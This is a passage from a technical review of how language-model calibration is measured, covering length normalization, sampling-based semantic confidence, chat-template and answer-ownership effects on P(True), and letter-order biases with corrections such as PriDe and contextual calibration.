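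| Model | Classification: product | Geometric mean | Corrected | Questions: product | Geometric mean | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 38.7 | 39.6 | 49.9 | 33.4 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 58.8 |

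On classification, length normalization alone made almost no difference on average, but it caused large gains and losses in individual cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised F1 from 55.9 to 64.1 on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, and lowered it from 83.4 to 80.0 on DBpedia. For Qwen2.5, it lowered F1 on 20 Newsgroups from 29.4 to 21.3. The gains on question answering were more consistent, though most of them came from OpenBookQA.

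The correction resembles the one by Holtzman and colleagues, who divide an option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. The main difference is the length normalization. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense left it out and divided the plain products by their baselines, average F1 on classification fell to 15.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Long labels have very small baselines, so the division overcompensates and the model picks long labels whatever the input.

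Dividing the plain products also lowered the same model's F1 on CommonsenseQA from 55.7 to 34.7, but Holtzman and colleagues' version of the division had raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on that test. The studies used different models and different neutral inputs, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

The evidence on calibration is more limited and comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In reliability diagrams averaged over the datasets, the corrected score came closest to the diagonal and had the lowest ECE of the methods compared. The model's higher accuracy with the correction may explain part of the lower ECE. The correction made results worse on AG News and SST-5, which have so few classes that the worked examples already showed every label.

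### The probability of a string and of a meaning

With free-text answers there is no list of options to divide by, and length is only part of the problem. The product is the probability of one string, but a user wants to know how likely the model is to be right, however it phrases the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning as the sum over all the strings that express it. If B is a function that assigns each reply z to a meaning, then

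P(meaning k | x) = Σ_{z : B(z) = k} P(z | x)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Nitrogen", 0.25 to "It's nitrogen" and 0.15 to "The most abundant gas is nitrogen". The remaining 0.30 goes to replies that mean oxygen. The most probable string has a probability of 0.30, but the confidence in nitrogen is 0.70. It would still be 0.70 if the model spread the same total over forty phrasings.

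Nobody can list every possible string, so the researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They draw 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. The answer counts as correct if that group's meaning matches the reference answer. This method needs no length correction because each reply counts once, whatever its length.

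To group the replies, the researchers extract the final answer by matching text patterns for most of the mathematics questions. For the other questions, a second language model (Qwen3-14B-Instruct) reduces each reply to a short answer and groups those it judges equivalent, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". Wrongly splitting a group lowers the confidence, and wrongly merging two groups raises it. Taking the largest group also biases confidence upward when two meanings are nearly tied. If each has a true probability of 0.50, the larger group in 50 samples will contain about 56% of the replies on average.

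### Why next-token training could calibrate meanings

Nothing in a base model's training mentions meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibration could arise anyway. Suppose that whenever a model puts 0.70 on its top meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. One could scale down every string with that meaning by the same factor, scale up all the others, and bring the top meaning to 0.60. The model's average loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text, would then fall by

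0.6 · ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.4 · ln(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.023

per question. The researchers prove a general version: a model is perfectly calibrated on its top meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every improvement of this kind that the model could easily learn. This is plausible, and related theorems support it, but nobody has proved it for language models.

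Whether the adjustment is easy depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability at the first token. It therefore needs to estimate how likely each meaning is before it has settled on any wording. The researchers prove that a model with such estimates throughout its reply would need only a small extra computation to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find that computation.

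The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models on questions where the model can estimate its own distribution of answers in advance. The model usually can't do this when a problem takes many steps of reasoning, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

To test the condition, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) to predict each model's own answers to school mathematics problems from the question alone. The add-ons did worst for step-by-step replies and for the smallest model's answers in sentences, which were also the cases with high calibration error. This correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and reply style.

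### Results for base and tuned models

The main experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and reply style. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contain math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt had five worked examples in the reply style the model was supposed to use.

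| Reply style | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase or full sentence | Nearly all well calibrated | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Step by step, GSM8K | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Step by step, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Underconfident | Overconfident |

The base models were calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, while a product of token probabilities would be unlikely to stay calibrated at both lengths. Calibration did not improve with model size; models with less than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest.

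Step-by-step replies are underconfident because confidence is measured as the most common answer's share of the vote. If 60% of a model's chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer will almost always be right, but its confidence will be only 0.60. Over many such questions, accuracy would exceed confidence by about 0.40.

One study compared Mistral-7B with two tuned versions, one fine-tuned on instructions and example responses and another that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, because fine-tuning on example responses uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of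 models, and although the theory does not predict good calibration after preference training, it gives no reason why that training must damage calibration.

These scores involve no answer letters, label mass or length normalization, so none of those choices can explain the tuned models' overconfidence here. The prompts did differ slightly, since the tuned models also received explicit format instructions.

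### Token products on long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues tested both approaches on much longer responses. Besides the letter probabilities described earlier, they collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Responses averaged 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

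Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is a token-based method meant to ignore differences in wording. For each token, it takes the most probable alternatives and uses a second model to sort them into those that agree with the meaning of the text and those that contradict it. It computes the token's confidence from these groups, then multiplies the confidences of all the tokens to get the confidence in the whole response.

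On long answers the product was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong, and calibration error was high across models and datasets. Simple arithmetic shows why. If every token had a confidence of 0.99, the results would be:

| Response | Tokens | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, all models | 286 | 0.056 | 0.99 |
| GPQA, instruction-tuned models | 1,123 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
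| GPQA, all models | 2,403 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 |

A response of 2,403 tokens would have a confidence of 0.70 only if the geometric mean of its token confidences were 0.99985. When every confidence is near zero, ECE roughly equals accuracy, so a model looks worse calibrated the more questions it gets right. Length normalization would not fix the score in this example, because it would give every response a confidence of 0.99 and ECE would then be 0.99 minus accuracy.

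Müller and colleagues also point out that a single wrong judgment by the second model can sharply lower the whole product, and that grammatical words such as "the" dilute the effect of the tokens that matter. CCP's developers designed it for individual claims within a text, but Müller and colleagues multiplied over the whole response because extracting claims from long scientific answers was expensive and often unreliable. Their result is therefore evidence against multiplying over long texts, but much weaker evidence against using CCP to check single claims.

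Length can also make a poor score look useful, because harder questions tend to get longer answers. Suppose half of the responses are short and 90% correct, and the other half are long and 50% correct. A score based only on length, with short responses ranked first, would have an AUC of 0.74 overall but 0.50 within each half. A product of token probabilities falls with length almost automatically, so an evaluator who pools easy and hard datasets should also report AUC among responses of similar length.

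Answer consistency was the method that did well. It samples ten responses per question and measures how many agree on the answer. Müller and colleagues call it well calibrated even for long chains of reasoning. Because the measures differ, this does not necessarily conflict with the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in step-by-step mathematics, partly on the same GSM8K problems. On multiple-choice tests, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, so they measured confidence that a single option is correct, and three of the four options are wrong.

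Their main comparison of methods also uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which doesn't detect a constant gap between the two. A score that is 0.20 too low in every bin has a correlation of 1 with accuracy and an ECE of 0.20.

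## The chat template and who appears to give the answer

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not specify whether the tuned model received its questions in a chat template. An evaluator can score the same four letters with or without a template. The template changes only the text around the question, but it can change the letters' probabilities.

### One question in two formats

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this with two prompts. With the nitrogen question, they would look like this:

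| Part of the prompt | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)." | "Answer the following multiple-choice question", in the user's turn |
| Question and four gases | Next lines of the same document | User's turn |
| "Answer:" | Last line of the document | Start of the assistant's turn |
| Where the letters are read | Right after "Answer:" | Right after "Answer:", with the turn still open |

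In the template, the assistant's turn has to stay open after "Answer:". If the software adds the token that ends a turn, the evaluator reads the letters' probabilities after the reply has ended. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reads token probabilities after unfinished sentences such as "I tossed a coin and it landed on", so it edits the models' templates to leave out the end-of-turn tokens.

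The opening line also differs between the two prompts, so any difference in the results is due to the role markers and the new instruction together.

### How much the template adds to ECE

The experiment covers six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. Each base model received the plain prompt, and each tuned model was tested both with the plain prompt and with the chat template. The last three columns below are calculated from the published ECEs. The template's share is the rise in ECE from adding the template to the tuned model, divided by the total rise from the base model to the tuned model with the template.

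| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | Rise from tuning | Rise from template | Template's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.197 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.322 | 0.038 | 11% |
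| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.023 | 16% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.131 | 0.027 | 17% |

On average, tuning added 13.1 percentage points of ECE and the template added another 2.74, about 17% of the combined rise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of miscalibration and that the template makes it worse. This is a fair summary of the average but not of every model, since the template accounts for about half of the rise in the two Llama models. The 17% figure is pulled down by Gemma 3 4B, which contributes 38% of the total rise across the six models. If each model is weighted equally, the template's mean share is 26%.

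Qwen3 4B's ECE barely changed in the template, but its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 73.0%. If ECE counts only top answers, as the Brier scores suggested, and the model was overconfident in every bin, then average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Qwen3 4B's confidence would then have risen from 0.94 to 0.97, with the higher accuracy offsetting nearly all of the effect on ECE. On the same assumptions, confidence rose by about 2 to 5 points in all six models, a much more even effect than the shares suggest.

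The Llama models may have the largest shares because their confidence had more room to rise. Without the template, their average confidence was about 0.81 and 0.87. Tuning had already raised the other four tuned models to between 0.93 and 0.97, so the template could add little before confidence reached its maximum of 1.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, because the experiment does not test the base model with the template. Suppose the template made no difference to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning would then add 0.051 in plain text but 0.100 in the template, and the difference of 0.049 could be credited to either the template or the tuning. Base models may have seen few role markers in training, but an evaluator could still test one by writing "User" and "Assistant" as ordinary words.

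Format uncertainty could explain some of the template's effect, since the paper doesn't state whether the letter probabilities were divided by the label mass. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has an implied confidence of 0.81 in plain text and 0.86 in the template. If those are raw values, a label mass of 0.94 in plain text and 1 in the template would produce the whole difference, even if the model were equally sure of its answers in both. Reporting the label mass in both formats would settle whether format uncertainty contributes to the effect.

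The effect on each model is also uncertain. If the test had only 285 questions, as most of the accuracies imply, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy gain in the template is a single question. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these ECEs. Still, ECE rose in all six models. If the models were independent and the template were equally likely to raise or lower ECE, that would happen one time in 64. The models come from only three families, so they aren't fully independent. The Brier score also got worse in all six, although for Llama 3.1 70B it rose only from 0.141 to 0.143.

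### Older chat models and system prompts

In 2023, He and colleagues drew their main results from tuned models given plain text, and those models were already overconfident. This supports the conclusion that tuning can damage calibration without the chat template. Their study is also a counterexample to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' claim that all earlier work had evaluated tuned models only in the chat format.

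Their conversation format used FastChat, a program that arranges text as an exchange between a person and an assistant. The results from this format are harder to reconcile with the newer experiment. Without worked examples, it made the tuned models underconfident in their bare letters, while the newer template made models more overconfident.

How each study measured confidence probably explains much of this disagreement. He and colleagues used raw confidence, which falls when a model prefers to begin its reply another way, and the larger tuned models sometimes kept their own format even after seeing five examples in a different one. The newer experiment began the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Adding a chat template may therefore lower confidence if the reply isn't prefilled and raise it if it is.

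Many templates also have a place for a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's first turn, and some fill it with default text. There is little evidence on how this affects calibration. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layman, or people of different races, genders and ages. The models' confidence estimates followed stereotypes about those people. Such estimates may not change in the same way as letter probabilities, but the result is a good reason to publish the system prompt along with the ECE.

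### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's

The second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues uses P(True), the probability that a model calls a proposed answer true. In one version, the proposed answer appears in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and the user then asks whether it is correct. In the other, the user's turn contains the question, the answer and the request to judge it.

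The researchers proposed each of the four options in turn, so every MMLU question produced four confidence values in each version. They also had models state their confidence as a percentage or in words. Those results are a poor guide to token probabilities, because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence and token-probability confidence are not interchangeable.

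| Model | ECE: base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, assistant's turn | Tuned, user's turn | Extra confidence in assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.161 | 13.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.022 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.403 | 31.2 |
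| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.192 | 15.8 |
| Average | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 15.8 |

Every tuned model assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 points on average. The same happened on other tests, with average differences of 19.5 points on GSM8K, 9.4 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 7.5 on MMLU questions without listed options. In a smaller check on OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, the difference was 7.6 points on MMLU.

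The template did not always worsen calibration here. Three of the six models had a lower ECE than with plain text when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and all six did when it was in the user's turn. The position of the answer within the template therefore mattered more than whether there was a template.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer to the user's turn before asking for its confidence. When confidence is measured with P(True), this closes about half of the ECE gap between the tuned models in ordinary use and their base models (0.098 of 0.191). Only the two Llama models reach the level of their base models, although the paper describes the overall result as comparable to base models. The improvement of "up to 26%" in the abstract comes from confidence stated in words.

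A prompt change can also lower ECE in this test without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One option in four is correct, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25% per option and add up to 100% across the four. The measured totals were about 198% in the assistant's turn and 135% in the user's. Any prompt change that makes a model call fewer answers true will bring the total closer to 100%.

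The Brier scores show how little the P(True) scores are worth in many of these models. A score of 0.25 for every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of

0.25 · (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 · (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The tuned models averaged 0.297 with the answer in the assistant's turn and 0.208 with it in the user's turn, both worse than this constant. Only Llama 3.1 70B (0.116) and Qwen3 30B (0.150) beat the constant with the answer in the user's turn.

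Qwen3 4B is an odd case because its confidence fell by 16.4 points in the user's turn but its ECE hardly changed. Its accuracy was 0.25 and its ECE in the assistant's turn was 0.214, so its average confidence was at most 0.464 there and at most 0.30 in the user's turn. An average confidence at most 0.05 above accuracy can't account for the ECE of 0.212 in the user's turn. The model must have been overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others, and moving the answer can't correct that.

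### Ownership bias and other explanations

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias". On their account, a model assigns more confidence to an answer in the assistant's turn because it would have generated that answer only if it were confident in it. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which should have raised confidence in answers from the user's turn. The results show that sycophancy did not have the stronger effect, but they do not rule out other explanations.

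The two prompts differ in more than the position of the answer, which the paper describes as the only difference. The assistant version needs a second user turn for the follow-up question, while the user version fits everything in one. The wording also differs in the printed prompts for stated confidence. The assistant version has "your answer" where the user version has "the answer", and the opening lines differ in the same way as in the template experiment.

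A few words about authorship can change a model's answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models arguments against their answers and varied only the clause giving the argument's source. When the clause attributed the argument to the model itself in an earlier session, the models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 points on average. This effect is on answers rather than confidence, but it is similar in size to some of the effects in the table.

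Format uncertainty is also a possible explanation here. The paper uses the raw probability of "true", which Guo and colleagues found can fail badly when a model tends to begin its reply differently. Suppose a model gives "true" and "false" 0.45 each in the assistant version. In the user version, it gives them 0.30 each and the other 0.40 to words such as "Yes" or "The". The raw score falls by 15 points, about the average effect in the experiment, although the model is evenly split in both versions. Dividing the probability of "true" by the total for "true" and "false" would remove this difference.

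A more basic problem is that the models didn't choose the answers. A model would have picked at most one of the four options, so in at least three cases out of four the assistant's turn contains an answer the model probably wouldn't have given. The explanation that a model trusts what it generated doesn't literally apply to those cases.

What the models may be doing is drawing a reasonable conclusion from a misleading transcript. Suppose an assistant is right on 70% of four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly. Someone who knows nothing about gases and sees the assistant answer "argon" should believe it with probability

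(0.25 × 0.70) / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.70

An answer that a user submits for checking carries no such recommendation. The model's own earlier answer comes from what it already knows about gases, so counting that answer as further evidence would be a mistake. But this would be a mistake in weighing evidence, and a model could make it about any assistant it considered competent.

### A test with answers the model chose

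Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment that avoids several of these problems. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and computed its confidence from the logits of the two answer letters. They then asked for a final answer in a second user turn. They either left the model's first answer visible in the model's turn or replaced it with "xx", so both conditions had the same number of turns.

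The second user turn also included advice from a fictitious other model, which agreed, disagreed or, in the neutral case, had its answer blanked out. Across these conditions, confidence in the first choice rose by 0.21 more when that choice was visible than when it was hidden. In the neutral case, the tested model never changed a visible answer. Judged against its confidence before the second turn, its confidence was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

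Simple copying doesn't explain this. The researchers gave the model an easy task, picking the even one of two numbers, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model then abandoned the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was left in place.

The best evidence for ownership comes from a version of the experiment in which the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. In the original experiment, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the first answer credited to another model, the rates were 31.3% when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. This also counts against the idea that a model would defer to any competent assistant. However, these rates only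 measure changes of answer, and the paper does not report the matching change in confidence.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about what makes a model treat an answer as its own. It found that models rated text more favorably when it appeared in the assistant's turn, but mostly when they had written it themselves, and that telling them who wrote it had little effect. If the same holds for token probabilities, forcing a model to consider all four options would understate the effect for the answer it actually chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could check this in their existing data by separating each model's preferred option from the other three.

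Putting an answer in the user's turn can also distort the model's confidence. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify when advice contradicted a hidden first answer, but its adjustment was close to correct, at 1.10 times, when the advice agreed. An evaluator who moves an answer to the user's turn might therefore replace overconfidence with too much doubt, especially if the wording suggests the answer is disputed.

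## Option order, labels and worked examples in the prompt

After choosing the chat template, an evaluator has to decide which gas to put next to each letter. Language models often give certain letters higher probability whatever option is beside them, so the confidence score depends partly on this pairing, even though it shouldn't matter.

### How a letter preference enters confidence

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, treat a letter's probability as the product of two factors. One is the model's prior for the letter. The other is its belief in the option, meaning the probability it would give that option if the letters had no effect. For letter ℓ next to option o,

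P(ℓ) = prior(ℓ) · belief(o) / Z

where Z makes the letters' probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the nitrogen question has only two options, nitrogen and oxygen. The model assigns nitrogen a probability of 0.60 based on content alone, and its prior is 0.70 for the label "A" and 0.30 for "B".

| Order | Product for "A" | Product for "B" | Answer | Confidence in nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nitrogen, B oxygen | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | Nitrogen | 0.78 |
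| A oxygen, B nitrogen | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | Oxygen | 0.39 |

Swapping the options halves the confidence in nitrogen and changes the answer.

A letter preference can also make a model overconfident when its beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Suppose every question in a test is like this one, the option with a belief of 0.60 is right 60% of the time, and it appears next to "A" on half the questions. On that half, the model picks this option with a confidence of 0.778 and is right 60% of the time. On the other half, it picks the less likely option with a confidence of 0.609 and is right 40% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.178 and 0.209, which average to an ECE of 0.19.

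### Preferences for letters and for positions

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2023 or earlier. In one experiment on MMLU, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. A model with no preference among the letters would have about the same accuracy whichever letter they chose.

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
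| Falcon 40B, base | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 40B, tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

The two Falcon models have almost the same accuracy in the original option order, but the base model favors C and the tuned model favors D. If tuning changes a model's letter preference, comparing ECE in a single option order mixes that change with any change in the calibration of its beliefs.

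"A" is normally also the first option, so the preference could be for the letter or for the position. To separate the two, the researchers measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that "B", for example, could label the first option, and 1.0 when they removed the letters. They conclude that the letters are the main cause of the preference.

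The evidence from open models is less clear because removing the letters also meant switching to length-normalized option-text scoring, and some models, including Llama 30B, still had a pronounced position preference. Other labels didn't solve the problem either. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 3.8 points with numbers and 8.1 with bracketed letters.

### Averaging over option orders

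One remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once next to every letter. The evaluator then averages each option's probabilities. In the example, confidence in nitrogen becomes (0.78 + 0.39)/2 = 0.58, and the model answers nitrogen regardless of the original order.

The result is slightly below the belief of 0.60. Averaging log-probabilities instead, then exponentiating and rescaling, recovers the belief exactly, because the letter priors contribute equally to both options and cancel:

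√(0.778 × 0.391) / [√(0.778 × 0.391) + √(0.222 × 0.609)] = 0.60

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests a method that multiplies each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order. This method picks the same answer as the formula above, but without the square root it counts the belief twice, so the rescaled confidence would be 0.69. The paper's results are unaffected because they depend only on the chosen answer, but an evaluator who used the product as a confidence score would overstate the model's confidence.

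Averaging over both option orders can reduce ECE, but only on questions where the model's probabilities depend on the order. For example, a model might answer 100 two-option questions, always with a confidence of 1. On 80 of them it chooses the same option in both orders and is right on 72. On the other 20 it always answers "A" and is right on 10. In a single order, its accuracy is 82% and its ECE is 0.18. After averaging, its confidence on those 20 questions falls to 0.50, which matches its accuracy on them, and ECE falls to 0.08. The remaining error comes from the eight questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in both orders.

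*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found this kind of error in confidence that models state in words. Where a model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, its stated confidence averaged 0.65 to 0.89, while accuracy was only 4% to 7%. Averaging token probabilities across the orders would have the same limitation, because the model makes the same mistake in every order.

### Estimating the letter prior

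Asking every question in four orders costs four times as much, so Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe. It needs no correct answers and works as follows:

1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run each in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations, exponentiate and rescale. Every option has appeared next to every letter, so the beliefs cancel and leave the prior. In the example, "A" gets √(0.778 × 0.609) = 0.688 and "B" gets √(0.222 × 0.391) = 0.295, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30.
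3. Average these priors over the sampled questions.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale. In the second order of the example, oxygen gets 0.609/0.70 = 0.87 and nitrogen 0.391/0.30 = 1.30, so confidence in nitrogen is 1.30/2.17 = 0.60.

With four options and a 5% sample, this averages 1.15 runs per question. The method recovers the belief exactly here because the example follows the formula. In practice, a model's prior can vary between questions, and its belief in an option can depend on the order of the options.

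PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers. Averaging over rotations also changed some high-confidence answers and made the distributions noticeably flatter. Averaging could therefore improve an overconfident model's ECE more than PriDe does, but Zheng and colleagues evaluated the methods by accuracy and by how evenly accuracy was spread across the option letters.

### Biases from worked examples

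Worked examples can change which letter a model favors. Llama 30B, for instance, avoided C without examples but favored it with five. An example's answer can also make a model more likely to choose the same letter, as happened when Llama-2-70B-Chat was given a format example ending in "Answer: C".

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, mostly with words as labels, and found that it favored labels that were frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order of four examples.

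Their correction, contextual calibration, keeps the examples but replaces the new review with a neutral input such as "N/A", as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense later did. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and rescaling makes the result for "N/A" 50%. A real review with a probability of 0.60 for "Positive" would then get

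(0.60/0.618) / [(0.60/0.618) + (0.40/0.382)] = 0.48

and the answer would change to "Negative". In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs without content. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News, a set of news topics, from 43.9% to 73.9% when there were no worked examples.

On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction and between 69.1% and 79.4% with it, depending on which text replaced the review. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where "N/A" introduces a bias. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and both are replaced with "N/A", the model leans towards yes because the two texts match. Dividing by this inflated probability of yes would then push real cases towards no.

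### Bias correction is not calibration in the sense of ECE

"Calibrate" in the title of Zhao and colleagues' paper means correcting a shift in the output, as one would zero a set of scales. They state in a footnote that this goal is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy. Both their method and PriDe subtract a fixed amount from each label's log-probability:

log P_corrected(ℓ) = log P(ℓ) − log prior(ℓ) + constant

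A model with no letter preference has the same prior for every letter, so the correction leaves its confidence unchanged. If such a model is right on 70% of questions and has a confidence of 0.99 in every answer, its ECE is 0.29 both before and after the correction.

Removing a model's preference for a label can make calibration worse. If 80% of the reviews in a test are positive, a calibrated model would give "Positive" a probability of 0.80 when a review gives no clue to its sentiment. Contextual calibration would lower that to about 0.50. This matters less for answer letters if the benchmark spreads its correct answers evenly over them.

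### Letter and order effects in current models

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and split letter bias into two parts. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. The skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed across the letters. A single score for letter bias combines the two, so different biases can produce similar scores. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same score on different benchmarks, but with opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

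Accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this is arithmetic. Each flipping question produces at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so

flip rate ≤ K · (1 − accuracy)

A model with 97% accuracy on four-option questions can flip its answer on at most 12% of them. Flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, so a small preference for one letter could decide the answer.

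Dividing by an estimated prior mainly reduced the skew and left almost all the flips. Combining each order with its reversal removed about a third of the flips, but partly by producing the same wrong answer each time. Both methods roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's letter on accuracy. These results concern answers rather than ECE, but they imply that a method can make a model look more stable while leaving it confident in wrong answers.

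There is less evidence on proprietary models. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study by Tamba tried every option order on four models available through an interface and could detect a position preference only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to reveal a preference. A strong model may therefore appear free of order effects on an easy benchmark but show them on a harder one.

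Shuffling the answer options across a whole benchmark and recomputing ECE is a weak test for these effects, because increases in confidence on some questions can offset decreases on others. *Mind the Gap* tried five random orders and found that they changed its results less than the choice of token for the answer letter did, but confidence on individual questions could still have changed considerably.

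### ECE over five prompts

Prompts can differ in more than option order and labels. The five that Karmakar and Chatterjee used also differed in wording, instruction placement, worked examples and output format.

Their appendix breaks ECE down by prompt only as the difference between raw and label-normalized ECE, but this is enough for a lower bound on how far the prompt moved ECE. Over the same 25 combinations of model and dataset, the difference averaged 0.247 with worked examples and 0.085 with the instruction first. For the difference to change that much, at least one of the two ECEs must have changed between the prompts. Their average changes must add up to at least

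0.247 − 0.085 = 0.162

so one of them changed by at least 0.081 on average. That is more than the rise of 0.067 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 after tuning. The bound doesn't show which of the two changed. Raw ECE is the more likely one, because it also moves with label mass.

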